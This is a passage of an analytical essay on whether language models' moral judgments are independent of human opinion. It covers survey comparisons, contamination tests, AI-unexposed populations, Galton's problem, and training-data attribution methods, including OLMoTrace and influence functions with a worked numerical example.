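| Model | Correlation with World Values Survey | Correlation with Pew 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Gemma (9 billion parameters) | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | −0.33 | −0.60 |

The best of these figures is far below the 0.95 that Dillion and colleagues found for everyday scenarios, partly because this task also requires knowledge of how countries differ. Half of the prompts began "People in [country] believe", so a high correlation mainly shows that a model has learned what people think, not that it reached the same view by itself.

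Some of the mismatch probably comes from the method. Averaged across models, stealing property was among the topics with the largest errors, but today's LLMs are unlikely to lack the information that people everywhere condemn theft. The researchers also coded "don't know" and missing answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1, which would make a country with many such answers look stricter than it is.

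*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) found that models make countries look too much alike. The variance in moral scores between countries was 0.075 in the World Values Survey and 0.138 in the Pew data. In the five models tested, it ranged from 0.004 to 0.021 on the World Values Survey topics and from 0.006 to 0.032 on the Pew topics, less than 30% of the survey variance in every case. No model identified, to a statistically significant degree, which topics divide countries most. The models also leaned towards calling conduct acceptable, whereas people on average leaned towards calling it unacceptable. All five models were small, and some date from 2019, so these figures may not hold for current systems.

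Huang and Lee tested newer models, but on differences between Americans. They gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party of each of 340 respondents and asked how that person would answer the two vaccine questions. On whether vaccines are safe, the variance of GPT-5.4-mini's predictions was about a quarter of the real variance, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 1.6 times the real variance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree that vaccines are safe, but only 4% did. A conventional statistical model given the same six facts matched the real answers better in four of six comparisons. LLMs therefore do not always underestimate how much people's answers vary, but these models do not seem to have retrieved the real answers.

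Measured agreement between a model and a population depends heavily on how researchers obtain the model's answers. Libovický put 143 questions adapted from the World Values Survey to four small models and measured the average squared gap between a model's answers and a population's on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, the gap was 0.009 between Americans and Britons and 0.069 between Germans and Iranians. When a model from the French company Mistral reasoned before answering, its gap with Americans was 0.022 if Libovický sampled many answers and 0.188 if the model always chose the most probable next word. Depending on the method, the same model was either about as close to Americans as another Western country is or much further from them than Germans are from Iranians.

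Even the closer match was superficial. People's answers to different questions are correlated. For example, those who want religion to play a larger role in society also tend to want mothers to stay at home. Libovický compared these patterns of correlation and found that the Mistral model's was further from the Americans' (1.62) than any two countries' patterns were from each other (0.64 to 0.95).

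If a model reproduces the survey poorly, that is some evidence that it did not memorise the survey, but not that its judgments are independent of human ones. A model that blended the views of the people who wrote most of its training text would also make countries look alike. Libovický cites a finding by Kazemi and colleagues (2024) that fits this explanation. When they compared GPT-4o with the World Values Survey, its error rate was about five times as high for languages with little digital text as for languages with plenty.

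### The timing problem

Writing new questions can keep a survey out of a model's training data, but because of the order of events, this method cannot protect both human and AI answers from each other's influence.

1. Any question that appeared in print or online before January 2026 may be in the training text, along with people's answers to it.
2. To be certain that the model has not seen a question, a researcher therefore has to write it after January 2026.
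3. People can answer the question only after the researcher has written it, so their answers also date from after January 2026.
4. By then the public has had ChatGPT for more than three years, and the respondents may have taken their views from AI directly or at second hand.

Models whose training text ends before LLMs became popular are an exception. If the text stops in mid-2021, for instance, a survey written and conducted in early 2022 is new to the model and free of ChatGPT's influence. Few such models are still in use, but researchers can recreate the gap by training a model only on old text, as some did before asking it old Gallup poll questions.

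| Human answers | Could the model have learned the question or its results? | Could AI have influenced the people? |
|---|---|---|
| Old and published | Yes | No |
| Old and never published | Not directly | No |
| New, to a question written after training | Not directly | Yes |
| Old, as a standard for a new version of the question | Only the old version | No |

### Ways around it

Old answers that nobody published avoid both problems, and university departments and polling firms may still have some questionnaires from the 1990s on file. But a model that has never seen a particular survey about divorce from that time will still predict fairly well what people thought, based on other texts. Unpublished answers are more useful if the question was unusual, because fewer other texts would help a model predict them. Researchers may also be able to use them only once, since the questions could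 end up in later training data after a researcher publishes the results or sends the questions to a company's model.

A researcher who has only the published questions can test whether a model has memorized them. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They gave each model the questionnaire's name and an item's number and asked for the exact wording. For the moral-foundations items, the similarity between the model's version and the real one averaged 0.17, lower than the 0.30 for a general definition of the relevant concern. When they instead hid one important word in each item, the models restored it 35% of the time.

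The models did much better at matching each moral-foundations item to the concern it measures, averaging 0.95, where guessing would give 0.2. Han and colleagues count this as a sign of contamination, but a careful reader who had never seen the questionnaire could also tell that an item about betraying one's group concerns loyalty. The hidden-word test is better evidence. Across all four questionnaires, GPT-5 restored 79% of the missing words, while the smallest Qwen model restored 29%.

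A memory test on a moral survey can't be interpreted without a control set of unpublished items written in the same style. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) illustrates this outside ethics. It used a quiz in which a model picks the original wording of a text from four versions. GPT-6 Luna picked the original in 26.1% of cases, slightly above the 25% that guessing would give, but it also did so in 26.0% of cases for unpublished texts. The slight preference came from the style of the originals and not from memory.

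Memorising a survey question is also different from memorising how people answered it, and the answers matter more here. Huang and Lee asked their three models about the published vaccine results, and all three replied that they did not recall them. This is weak evidence of a clean baseline, since text can influence a model that cannot report having read it. Tests for memorised results can therefore reveal contamination but cannot rule it out.

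A third approach is to change an old question enough that a memorised answer no longer fits, while keeping the features that led people to answer as they did. A question about cheating on taxes could become one about a shopkeeper who hides part of the week's takings. If the model's verdicts still match the old human answers across many such changes, the model has at least learned something more general than the published survey results.

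The closest existing result comes from MMLU, a large set of exam questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that when researchers asked the questions indirectly, accuracy on ethics fell by an average of 20 percentage points across six models, as large a drop as in any subject. This suggests that the models had relied partly on familiar wording, although the indirect questions may simply have been harder.

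However, a new version may also change people's answers. Schröder and colleagues showed how much one word can matter when they replaced "shame" with "shave". Researchers can check for such a change only by asking people today, who may have been influenced by AI. A partial remedy is to ask them both versions. If their answers to the original match those from 2010, AI has probably not moved opinion on that subject by much, and their answers to the new version are more trustworthy. Two opposite changes could still cancel out and make the original result look stable.

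### What the old answers cannot cover

People's moral views change for reasons unrelated to AI. Americans became much more accepting of same-sex relationships in the decades before ChatGPT. If a 2026 model disagrees with a survey from 1995, it may have learned newer views from later writing. Such changes also affect the estimate of copying above. If a view was rare in 2010 and common by 2020, using the 2010 figure makes an ordinary match between a person and an AI today look like strong evidence that the person copied the AI.

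Keeping the same wording for decades lets researchers compare generations, but the wording suits people better than models. Questions about life satisfaction don't apply to a model, so Libovický left out personal questions and changed phrases such as "your life" to "human life". *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* considered the questions on homosexuality and abortion but noted the risk that models would refuse to answer. Leaving out such questions removes some of the topics on which people disagree most. Single ratings of broad categories also hide the reasons behind them. For example, two people who both rate euthanasia at 5 may have different cases in mind.

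Many moral questions are missing from these surveys. None of the 19 kinds of conduct in the World Values Survey's list or the eight in Pew's concerns the treatment of animals. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has an item on whether hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do, but someone could agree with that and still buy eggs from caged hens. Testing whether a model's judgment of battery cages is independent of human opinion would require an older, more specialised poll. There may be no useful poll on questions that hardly anyone had considered before 2022, such as how to treat AI systems.

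The samples are uneven too. The Moral Machine's participants were volunteers, mostly young men with a college education, and early users of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire were largely visitors to a research website. Even in the carefully run General Social Survey, only 38% of those eligible for the follow-on took part, and Huang and Lee could use complete answers from just 340 people. National averages in the World Values Survey don't show disagreement within each country, and its seventh wave left out well over a hundred countries. Most of the people in these records also had schools, newspapers and television in common with the people who wrote the models' training text, so a sample with less of that shared background would have to come from populations that the main surveys rarely reach.

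## Can people who have barely encountered AI serve as a comparison group?

A researcher who wants human answers free of AI's influence can also survey people today who have barely encountered AI. Unlike the 2010 respondents, these people can still answer new questions. A researcher could write a question after a model's training has ended, then ask both the model and a farmer who has never been online. That would avoid the timing problem if there are enough such people and AI has not influenced them through others.

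### Who has not used AI

The United Nations agency for digital technologies estimates that 2 billion people do not use the internet, down from 2.1 billion in 2025 (ITU, 2026). In low-income countries 32% of people are online, compared with 93% in high-income ones. Rural people are less likely to be online than urban people (63% against 82%), and women slightly less likely than men (74% against 79%). About 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G signal, so about 1.7 billion of the people now offline could connect if they had a phone and could afford the data.

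Many more people are online but do not use AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, ranging from 5.7% in Cambodia to 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), reports Microsoft's second-quarter figure as 18.8%.

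The figures for individual countries are rough. Microsoft bases them on usage data from its own products, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. Twelve West African countries, including Nigeria and Niger, have the same figure of 10.1%, and eight in East Africa share 7.6%, so these are probably regional estimates. Even in the United States, estimates depend on the measure. Microsoft's second-quarter figure is 33.0% of working-age Americans, while *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 49% of adults said they use chatbots.

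National averages can also lead a researcher to choose the wrong people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. The order of the countries in Gallup's results is almost the reverse of their order in Microsoft's.

| Country | Ages 15–64 who used generative AI in early 2026 (Microsoft) | Ages 15–22 who use AI daily (Gallup) |
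|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 42.2% | 20% (UK, Canada and US) |
| Canada | 37.3% | 20% (UK, Canada and US) |
| United States | 31.3% | 20% (UK, Canada and US) |
| Italy | 30.2% | About 35% |
| Japan | 22.5% | About 35% |
| Brazil | 19.1% | Almost 40% |

The two columns measure different things, and Gallup ran its survey online, so its young Brazilians all had internet access. Still, a researcher who chose Brazil for its low national figure and recruited students there would find heavy users. In the United States, Britain and Canada, nearly half of young people had used AI at most a few times in the past month. People who rarely use AI are therefore easy to find in rich countries too, though they live among people who use it often.

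### Using AI and being reached by it

Indirect exposure to AI is hard to detect. People who hear a sermon, or a charity's radio programme about child marriage, cannot tell whether a chatbot drafted it, so they cannot reliably report whether they have encountered AI output.

People with no indirect exposure to AI are probably hard to find. Suppose a woman talks about right and wrong with ten people, and each has an 18.8% chance of using AI, the worldwide figure. The chance that none of them uses it is 0.812¹⁰, or about 12%. At Cambodia's rate of 5.7%, the chance is 56% with ten such contacts and 5% with fifty.

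The calculation assumes that AI users are spread evenly, but they cluster in cities and among the young, so an elderly villager is more likely to have no AI user among her contacts than the calculation implies. And a contact who uses a chatbot only to fix a motorbike passes on no moral views from it. Still, the calculation shows why never having used AI is a poor proxy for never having been influenced by it. Exposure is a matter of degree, and even among the least exposed, most people probably have some.

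### How far exposure can move a judgment

Indirect exposure would matter little if AI could not change moral views. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether it can, using two chatbots they built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules (deontology), such as a rule against harming anyone, and the other judged actions by how much overall well-being they would produce (utilitarianism).

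In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, and then judged it again. They averaged about 49 exchanges each. Two weeks after that, they judged all the dilemmas once more without a chatbot.

Each dilemma asked whether a harmful act was appropriate. In half of them the harm would bring about a better outcome overall, so rules and outcomes pulled in different directions. In the other half the benefit was too small to justify the harm, and both gave reason to reject the act. Comparing the two halves yields separate scores for a person's concern with outcomes (U) and with rules (D), by a method that Conway and Gawronski published in 2013:

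U = P(reject | harm not worth it) − P(reject | harm worth it)

D = P(reject | harm worth it) / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts where the harm is not worth it, and five of the ten where it is, has U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and D = 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. A person can score high on both. Counting "yes" and "no" answers would not separate the two, because a person who accepts more harm might care more about outcomes or less about rules.

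The two groups had nearly identical scores at the start. Right after the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on D than the other group, and people who had talked to the outcome-based chatbot scored 0.98 higher on U. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a gap of 0.53 means the average person in the rule-based group scored higher on D than about 70% of the other group.

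A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, the rule-based chatbot raised D by 0.77 standard deviations and lowered U by 0.75, and the outcome-based one raised U by 0.67. Participants then considered 11 proposed government policies, including legal euthanasia and compulsory vaccination, which the chatbots had not discussed. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot, by raising D, made people less willing to vote for each one. This estimate is less secure than the others because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not the D scores, and people with high D scores may differ in other ways.

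People faced the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some of the lasting effect in the first experiment could come from remembering particular arguments. The chatbots were also unusually one-sided. An everyday assistant that lays out several views might move people less in an hour, but people use such assistants for years. The most useful result for choosing a comparison group is how long the effect lasted, because Microsoft's figures cover only the past quarter and Gallup's question covered only the past month. Someone who stopped using chatbots before then may still hold a view that one of them argued for.

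### Little exposure and little presence in the training text

People whom AI has not influenced, like respondents to old surveys, may still have drawn their value judgments from the same sources as the model. An American woman of 80 who has never used a computer may have got her view of caged hens from the same newspapers and sermons that the model was trained on.

The Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian lowlands, have little written literature in their own language. AI has probably had little influence on a Tsimane' farmer, and people like her wrote very little of what the model learned from. If she and the model reach the same verdict, copying in either direction is a less likely explanation than it would be for the American, so a researcher can learn more from their agreement.

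This double advantage depends on models resembling some populations less than others. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Which Humans?* by giving one of OpenAI's GPT models questions from the World Values Survey and comparing its answers with those of people in 65 countries. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and similar countries. The correlation between a country's cultural distance from the United States and the model's resemblance to its people was −0.70.

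That correlation partly follows from how cultural distance is measured. The measure also comes from answers to the World Values Survey, so any set of answers close to the American ones must generally be far from those that are unlike them. The researchers' discovery was that the model's answers were close to the American ones in the first place. Many of the questions also concern trust, religion or politics, so the result is only partly about moral judgment.

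Later models showed the same leaning. In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, ten survey questions, including whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable. They compared the answers with data from 107 countries and territories. When the prompt didn't name a country, every model answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models to answer as a person from a given country improved the match for 71% to 81% of the countries.

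The newer models had therefore learned something about what people elsewhere think, but did not give those views by default. A test of independence should use the default answers. However, neither study included people who live mainly outside the reach of national surveys. It is reasonable to guess that the resemblance is even weaker for the Tsimane', but this would need to be tested.

### Moral judgment in small-scale societies

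Anthropologists have collected moral judgments from people who have barely encountered AI. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) interviewed 322 people in ten places. Eight were small-scale societies, which live largely by hunting, herding or gardening and deal mostly with people they know. These societies included the Tsimane', the Hadza of Tanzania and villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The other two places were Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine.

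The interviewers told short stories about someone doing something wrong and varied whether the person had meant to do it. In one, a man at a market walks off with someone else's bag, either to steal it or because he mistakes it for his own. Other stories were about violence, poisoning a water supply and breaking a food taboo. Intention made a large difference to how bad people thought the act was in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village, but very little on Yasawa.

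Some patterns of judgment varied much less. People in every society took intentions or circumstances into account to some degree, and most treated self-defence and necessity as excuses. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the heavy weight on intention in industrial societies may be a fairly recent cultural development rather than a fixed part of human moral judgment.

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse looked for what societies share. They read ethnographies (accounts anthropologists write after living with a people) of 60 societies and looked for passages that judged seven kinds of behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours, being brave and respecting other people's property. Of 962 judgments, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire someone who stole openly, because it showed that he feared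 nobody.

These results limit what agreement with a small-scale society can show. Where nearly all societies agree, as they do about helping relatives, a model could have learned the view from almost any text, and human nature may explain why people everywhere hold it. Where societies differ, a model's judgments will usually match those of the societies that wrote the most. The most informative case would be a model whose judgments were closer to Yasawa's than to Los Angeles's, for example if it judged an accidental poisoning nearly as harshly as a deliberate one. Even then, it might have learned the view from laws that hold companies liable for pollution even when it was accidental, or from Barrett's paper.

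### Galton's problem

A favourable judgment of bravery in 60 societies could amount to far fewer than 60 independent pieces of evidence. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs among about 350 peoples to the Anthropological Institute, and Francis Galton asked how many of the cases were independent. Two peoples may share a custom because both inherited it from an older people, or because one borrowed it from the other. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem. It is the same problem as with the woman and her chatbot, but between whole societies.

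The usual remedy is to choose societies that are unlikely to have inherited or borrowed from one another. Murdock and White (1969) sorted the world's well-described societies into clusters of close relatives and neighbours, then took one from each to form the 186-society *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample*. They also specified a place and date for each society, often early in its contact with Europeans. Curry and colleagues used a smaller sample, for which other anthropologists had randomly selected one society from each of 60 cultural areas.

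A newer approach uses language family trees to count how many times a custom changed, instead of how many societies have it. Suppose ten Pacific peoples all punish theft from gardens, and the tree suggests that their common ancestors already did. The rule then arose once, so the ten peoples count as one case. If the rule instead appears on three separate branches whose ancestors lacked it, it counts as three cases, unless one branch borrowed it from another.

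Choosing distant societies is a good way to rule out shared inheritance and borrowing between neighbours, but it is less effective against influences that spread worldwide. Missionaries, colonial courts and state schools reached nearly every society that an anthropologist could visit today. Most people on Yasawa are Christians, and the Bible and commentaries on it are plentiful in any large collection of text. If a Yasawan and an LLM both say that one should forgive a thief who repents, both judgments may come from the Bible.

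Sampling also can't make the model independent of the human groups, although it can make those groups more independent of one another. An LLM's training text in effect draws on every society that has written anything down, and on many others through the people who wrote about them. Ethnographies are a particular worry because they describe the people a researcher would otherwise expect to be missing from that text.

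### Who is left, and how they differ

People who do not use AI differ from those who do in many other ways, and researchers comparing the two groups can easily mistake the effect of one of these differences for an effect of AI. Suppose that 80% of older people and 40% of younger people in some country disapprove of divorce, and that AI has changed nobody's mind. If three-quarters of non-users are older, 70% of non-users will disapprove (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40%). If only a quarter of users are older, 50% of users will disapprove, and the gap of 20 percentage points will be entirely due to age.

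Comparing people of the same age removes that gap, and a researcher can also match people by income, schooling and religion. But the method needs users and non-users who are otherwise alike. A village where nobody uses AI has no users to compare, and a 25-year-old in Singapore who avoids it is probably unusual in other ways. People may also avoid AI because of their values, as in a religious community that forbids it. Gallup had a similar problem with loneliness, which was more common among young people who used AI as a friend. Gault quotes the researchers as saying they could not tell whether loneliness led to AI use or the other way round.

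Interviewing people face to face avoids AI-written survey answers, but translators can still influence the results. A translator has to choose a word for "wrong", and the nearest local word may mean "shameful", "forbidden" or "unlucky". Researchers often check a translation by having a second person translate the question back into the original language, but this can miss a word that is accurate but sounds odd. If the team uses an AI translator, as it might to save money, the questionnaire exposes respondents to AI output.

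Some questions are hard to ask without suggesting an answer. A villager whose hens run loose under the house may never have heard of a battery cage, so the interviewer has to describe one. "A cage too small for the hen to spread its wings" emphasizes the harm to the hen, while "a cage that keeps the hen safe from dogs and makes eggs cheap" emphasizes the benefits. Either way, some of the judgment will come from the researcher's own culture, which is probably well represented in the model's training text. Giving each description to half the respondents would at least show how much the wording matters.

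The group is also shrinking, at a speed that depends on how it is defined. The number of people offline fell by about 100 million in a year, and at that pace there would still be plenty in the 2030s. The estimated share of working-age people who use AI rose from 15.1% in the first half of 2025 to 18.8% a year later, so a large majority still don't use it. No statistics agency counts the people whose teachers, priests and relatives don't use AI either, but their number must be falling faster, since a person leaves this group as soon as one of those contacts starts using AI.

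### A study that measures exposure

Measuring each person's exposure to AI and following the same people as it changes would be better than comparing users with non-users. Researchers might interview 3,000 adults from several unrelated language families, in 60 villages where phone companies are about to improve the network. They would place each person on an exposure scale such as this one.

| Level | Contact with AI |
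|---|---|
| 0 | No known contact, and nobody the person goes to for advice uses AI |
| 1 | Hears sermons, lessons or broadcasts from people who use AI to prepare them |
| 2 | Goes for advice to someone who uses a chatbot |
| 3 | Has used a chatbot, but not for advice |
| 4 | Asks a chatbot for advice |

Respondents cannot report the lower levels accurately, so the researchers would also have to interview the people respondents name as advisers, along with the local teacher, preacher and radio host. The moral questions should include many on which leading models disagree with most villagers at the start, because people who already agree with a model cannot move towards it. Some questions would stay the same in every round, while others would be new each time in case people remember their earlier answers.

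Suppose that agreement with the models rises from 40% to 52% over three years in villages that get the better network, and from 40% to 45% in villages still waiting for it. The 5-point rise in the waiting villages is how much opinion would have changed anyway, so the estimated effect of the network is 12 − 5 = 7 percentage points. This assumes that opinion in both sets of villages would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

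A better network also brings video, news and contact with distant relatives, any of which could change people's minds. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers could lend phones to volunteers and choose at random which phones have a chatbot for the first year. They would have to warn the volunteers that the chatbot might alter their moral views, given what Lyu and colleagues found. Some volunteers would also drop out. Lyu and colleagues' first experiment lost 34 of its 160 participants in three weeks. In a three-year study, the young people who leave for the city would be the hardest to trace and the most exposed to AI.

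A study like this could estimate how far AI moves people's moral judgments, and whether people at level 0 agreed with the models before AI reached them. If they did, AI output probably didn't cause the agreement. But something else, such as a scripture or an evolved dislike of cruelty, could still have influenced both the villagers' judgments and the models'. Interviews also can't show how a model reached its verdict. That requires evidence about the model, starting with the texts its developers trained it on.

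## Can a model's moral judgments be traced to the texts it was trained on?

Suppose an LLM answers that battery cages are wrong because they cause needless suffering. An investigator with access to its training data can search for texts that resemble this answer or for texts that influenced it, and the two searches may find different texts. Thousands of pages may contain the phrase "needless suffering", but the model would probably have given the same answer if any one of them had been removed. A veterinary paper on bone fractures might share no phrase with the answer and still have made the model more likely to give it.

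Researchers can measure how closely a model's moral judgments resemble its training texts just by searching those texts. Measuring how much the texts influenced the judgments is much harder, because researchers have to estimate how the model would have turned out with different training data.

### Which texts resemble the answer?

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, publishes the training data of its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo model's answer with all 3.2 billion of its training documents, which contain 4.6 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words).

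The search is fast because the tool's index lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Looking up a phrase is then like looking up a name in a telephone directory. The tool works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest runs of words in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest results, which tend to be long or unusual. It keeps at most one run for every 20 tokens of the answer.
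3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine score that counts the words a document shares with the question and answer and gives rare words more weight.

In an answer about cages, the second step would be more likely to keep "hens in battery cages" than "it is important to". A search takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

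Exact matching misses anything a model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this with copied code in which variable names had changed. OLMoTrace, which relies on exact matching, worked well on fragments of seven tokens. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 points below a competing method's, because each new name interrupted the match. Exact matching would probably have more trouble with moral opinions, which are even easier to reword than code.

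In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, then used OLMoTrace to trace the answers of one of them, OLMo-2-32B. For its 26,382 English answers, 96.4% of the retrieved documents came from pretraining. Document counts from Liu and colleagues show that pretraining also supplies nearly all of the model's data, so the high share doesn't show that post-training hardly matters.

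| Stage of training | Share of all training documents | Share of documents retrieved for English moral answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| Mid-training (a shorter stage on selected text) | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Post-training | 0.05% | 2.8% |

Post-training documents therefore turned up about 50 times as often as expected from their number. This could mean that they had a large effect on the model's moral answers, or only that they contain explanations in the same style as those answers. Farid and colleagues raise the second possibility when they discuss the other languages.

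About 3.1% of the tokens in the English answers matched the retrieved texts word for word, whether or not the answers agreed with the human verdict. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model abstracts from its training data instead of reproducing it. The low figure makes it unlikely that the model was reproducing long passages, but it includes only the matches that survived OLMoTrace's filter, so the full overlap is probably higher.

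A model can copy a decision from its training texts without copying their wording. Only about 1% of the matching tokens were in the part of the answer that gave the decision, but this kind of search can't trace a decision such as "not permissible" because the phrase is too short and common.

The page retrieved most often for English answers was a textbook chapter on ethical decision-making in management, followed by an online debate about utilitarianism and a Christian pastor's blog that compared abortion with the Holocaust. These matches are not enough to conclude that the pastor shaped the model's ethics, because some matches were only terms from moral theory, phrases repeated from the question or instructions about the format of the answer.

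### Does shared reasoning need shared sources?

Farid and colleagues' main conclusion from the tracing is that "shared moral reasoning does not require shared training evidence." Models reasoned similarly across six languages, with utilitarian reasoning the most common in five of them, but the retrieved documents differed. For example, DCLM, a large web crawl, supplied more than 90% of the documents for English answers but only 18% for Russian ones.

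If this conclusion were right, a model could reach similar moral reasoning from separate bodies of text, which would matter for independence. But the method would have found different documents in any case, because a Russian sentence can match only Russian text, even if the model learned the idea behind it from English. OLMo-2 is mainly an English-language model, so English writing may well have shaped its reasoning in every language. Farid and colleagues also used two different models, measuring the similarity in reasoning in answers from Qwen-3.5-27B but tracing the answers of OLMo-2-32B.

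In their ethics statement, they warn that the matches do not show that any document caused a moral judgment, and Liu and colleagues give the same warning about OLMoTrace in general. The result shows only that answers in different languages resemble different texts, and it remains unknown whether the reasoning came from the same texts.

A training text's resemblance to a model's output may be a poor substitute for its influence on that output. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 ways of ranking training texts, using seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Methods of the same type agreed moderately well. Agreement between different types, such as those that count shared words and those that estimate influence, was low and varied with the task.

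### Influence functions

The most direct way to measure a text's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes. Doing this for each of billions of texts is impossible, so researchers use an influence function, a formula that estimates the result without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with those parameters predicts text z. Training looks for the parameters θ* with the lowest average loss over all N texts. To find the influence of one text z, give it a small extra weight ε, so that training now minimises

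(1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Call the new best parameters θ(ε). At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, which gives

(1/N) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Here ∇L is the gradient, a list with one slope for each parameter. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, shows how the parameters respond to the extra weight:

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

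H is the Hessian, a table of how each slope of the average loss changes as each parameter moves. The last step is to choose a number f that measures the answer of interest, such as how much more probable the model makes "wrong" than "acceptable" when someone asks about battery cages. By the chain rule, the influence of z on f is

I(z) = df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The small T means the lists on either side are multiplied entry by entry and the products added up. Reading from the right, ∇L(z, θ*) gives the direction in which the text pushes the parameters, and is close to zero if the model already predicts the text well. H⁻¹ converts this push into a movement, which is small where the rest of the training data holds the parameters firmly. ∇f gives the effect of that movement on the answer. A positive score means more weight on the text would raise f. Since each text normally has a weight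 of 1/N, removing z changes f by about −I(z)/N.

### An example with four texts

A hypothetical model with a single parameter, θ, rates how wrong a practice is by multiplying the suffering it causes by θ. Its training data consists of four texts, each of which gives a practice a suffering score x and a wrongness rating y. The loss on each text is ½(θx − y)², and the average loss is lowest at θ = 3. None of the texts mentions hens, but when someone asks about keeping hens in battery cages, which has a suffering score of 2, the model gives a rating of 3 × 2 = 6.

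The text on veal crates (x = 2, y = 8) has a gradient of x(θx − y) = 2 × (6 − 8) = −4. The Hessian is the average of x², which is 2.5. The rating for battery cages is 2θ, so its slope is 2. The text's estimated influence on that rating is therefore −(2 × 1/2.5 × −4) = 3.2, and removing the text should change the rating by −3.2/4 = −0.8. Retraining on the other three texts shows the true change.

| Text | Suffering (x) | Wrongness (y) | Estimated change in the battery-cage rating if removed | True change |
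|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tethering a goat | 1 | 2 | +0.20 | +0.22 |
| Docking a puppy's tail | 1 | 4 | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| Transporting live sheep | 2 | 4 | +0.80 | +1.33 |
| Veal crates | 2 | 8 | −0.80 | −1.33 |

The formula correctly predicts the direction of every change but underestimates the larger ones, because it assumes a tiny change in weight, whereas each text here makes up a quarter of the data. In a large dataset, the error for a single text would usually be much smaller. The example also shows that influence differs from resemblance, since a search for "battery cage" would find none of these texts, although together they determine the model's answer.

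### Why large models need approximations

The Hessian of a model with eight billion parameters has 64 billion billion entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that avoid doing so. The simplest, GradSim, does not use the Hessian and checks whether a text's gradient points in the same direction as the question's. TrackStar compresses the gradients and replaces the Hessian with a smaller table of how their entries vary together. K-FAC approximates each layer's part of the Hessian separately by combining two much smaller tables.

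The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum, but developers usually stop before then. A common remedy, damping, adds a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian so that the matrix can be inverted, but the result is no longer quite the effect of removing a text.

Early tests of influence functions on LLMs went badly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two chatbots on a mixture in which 8% of the examples were harmful, then tried to trace the models' harmful answers to those examples. Three older influence methods ranked a harmful example first in 0.1% to 7.3% of cases for Llama 2 and 10% to 21.2% for Mistral. A simpler method, which compared a model's internal activity on the answer with its activity on each example, did so in at least 96% of cases. Li and colleagues blame approximation errors, uncertainty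 about whether training had reached a minimum, and the fact that changing a model's parameters need not change what it says.

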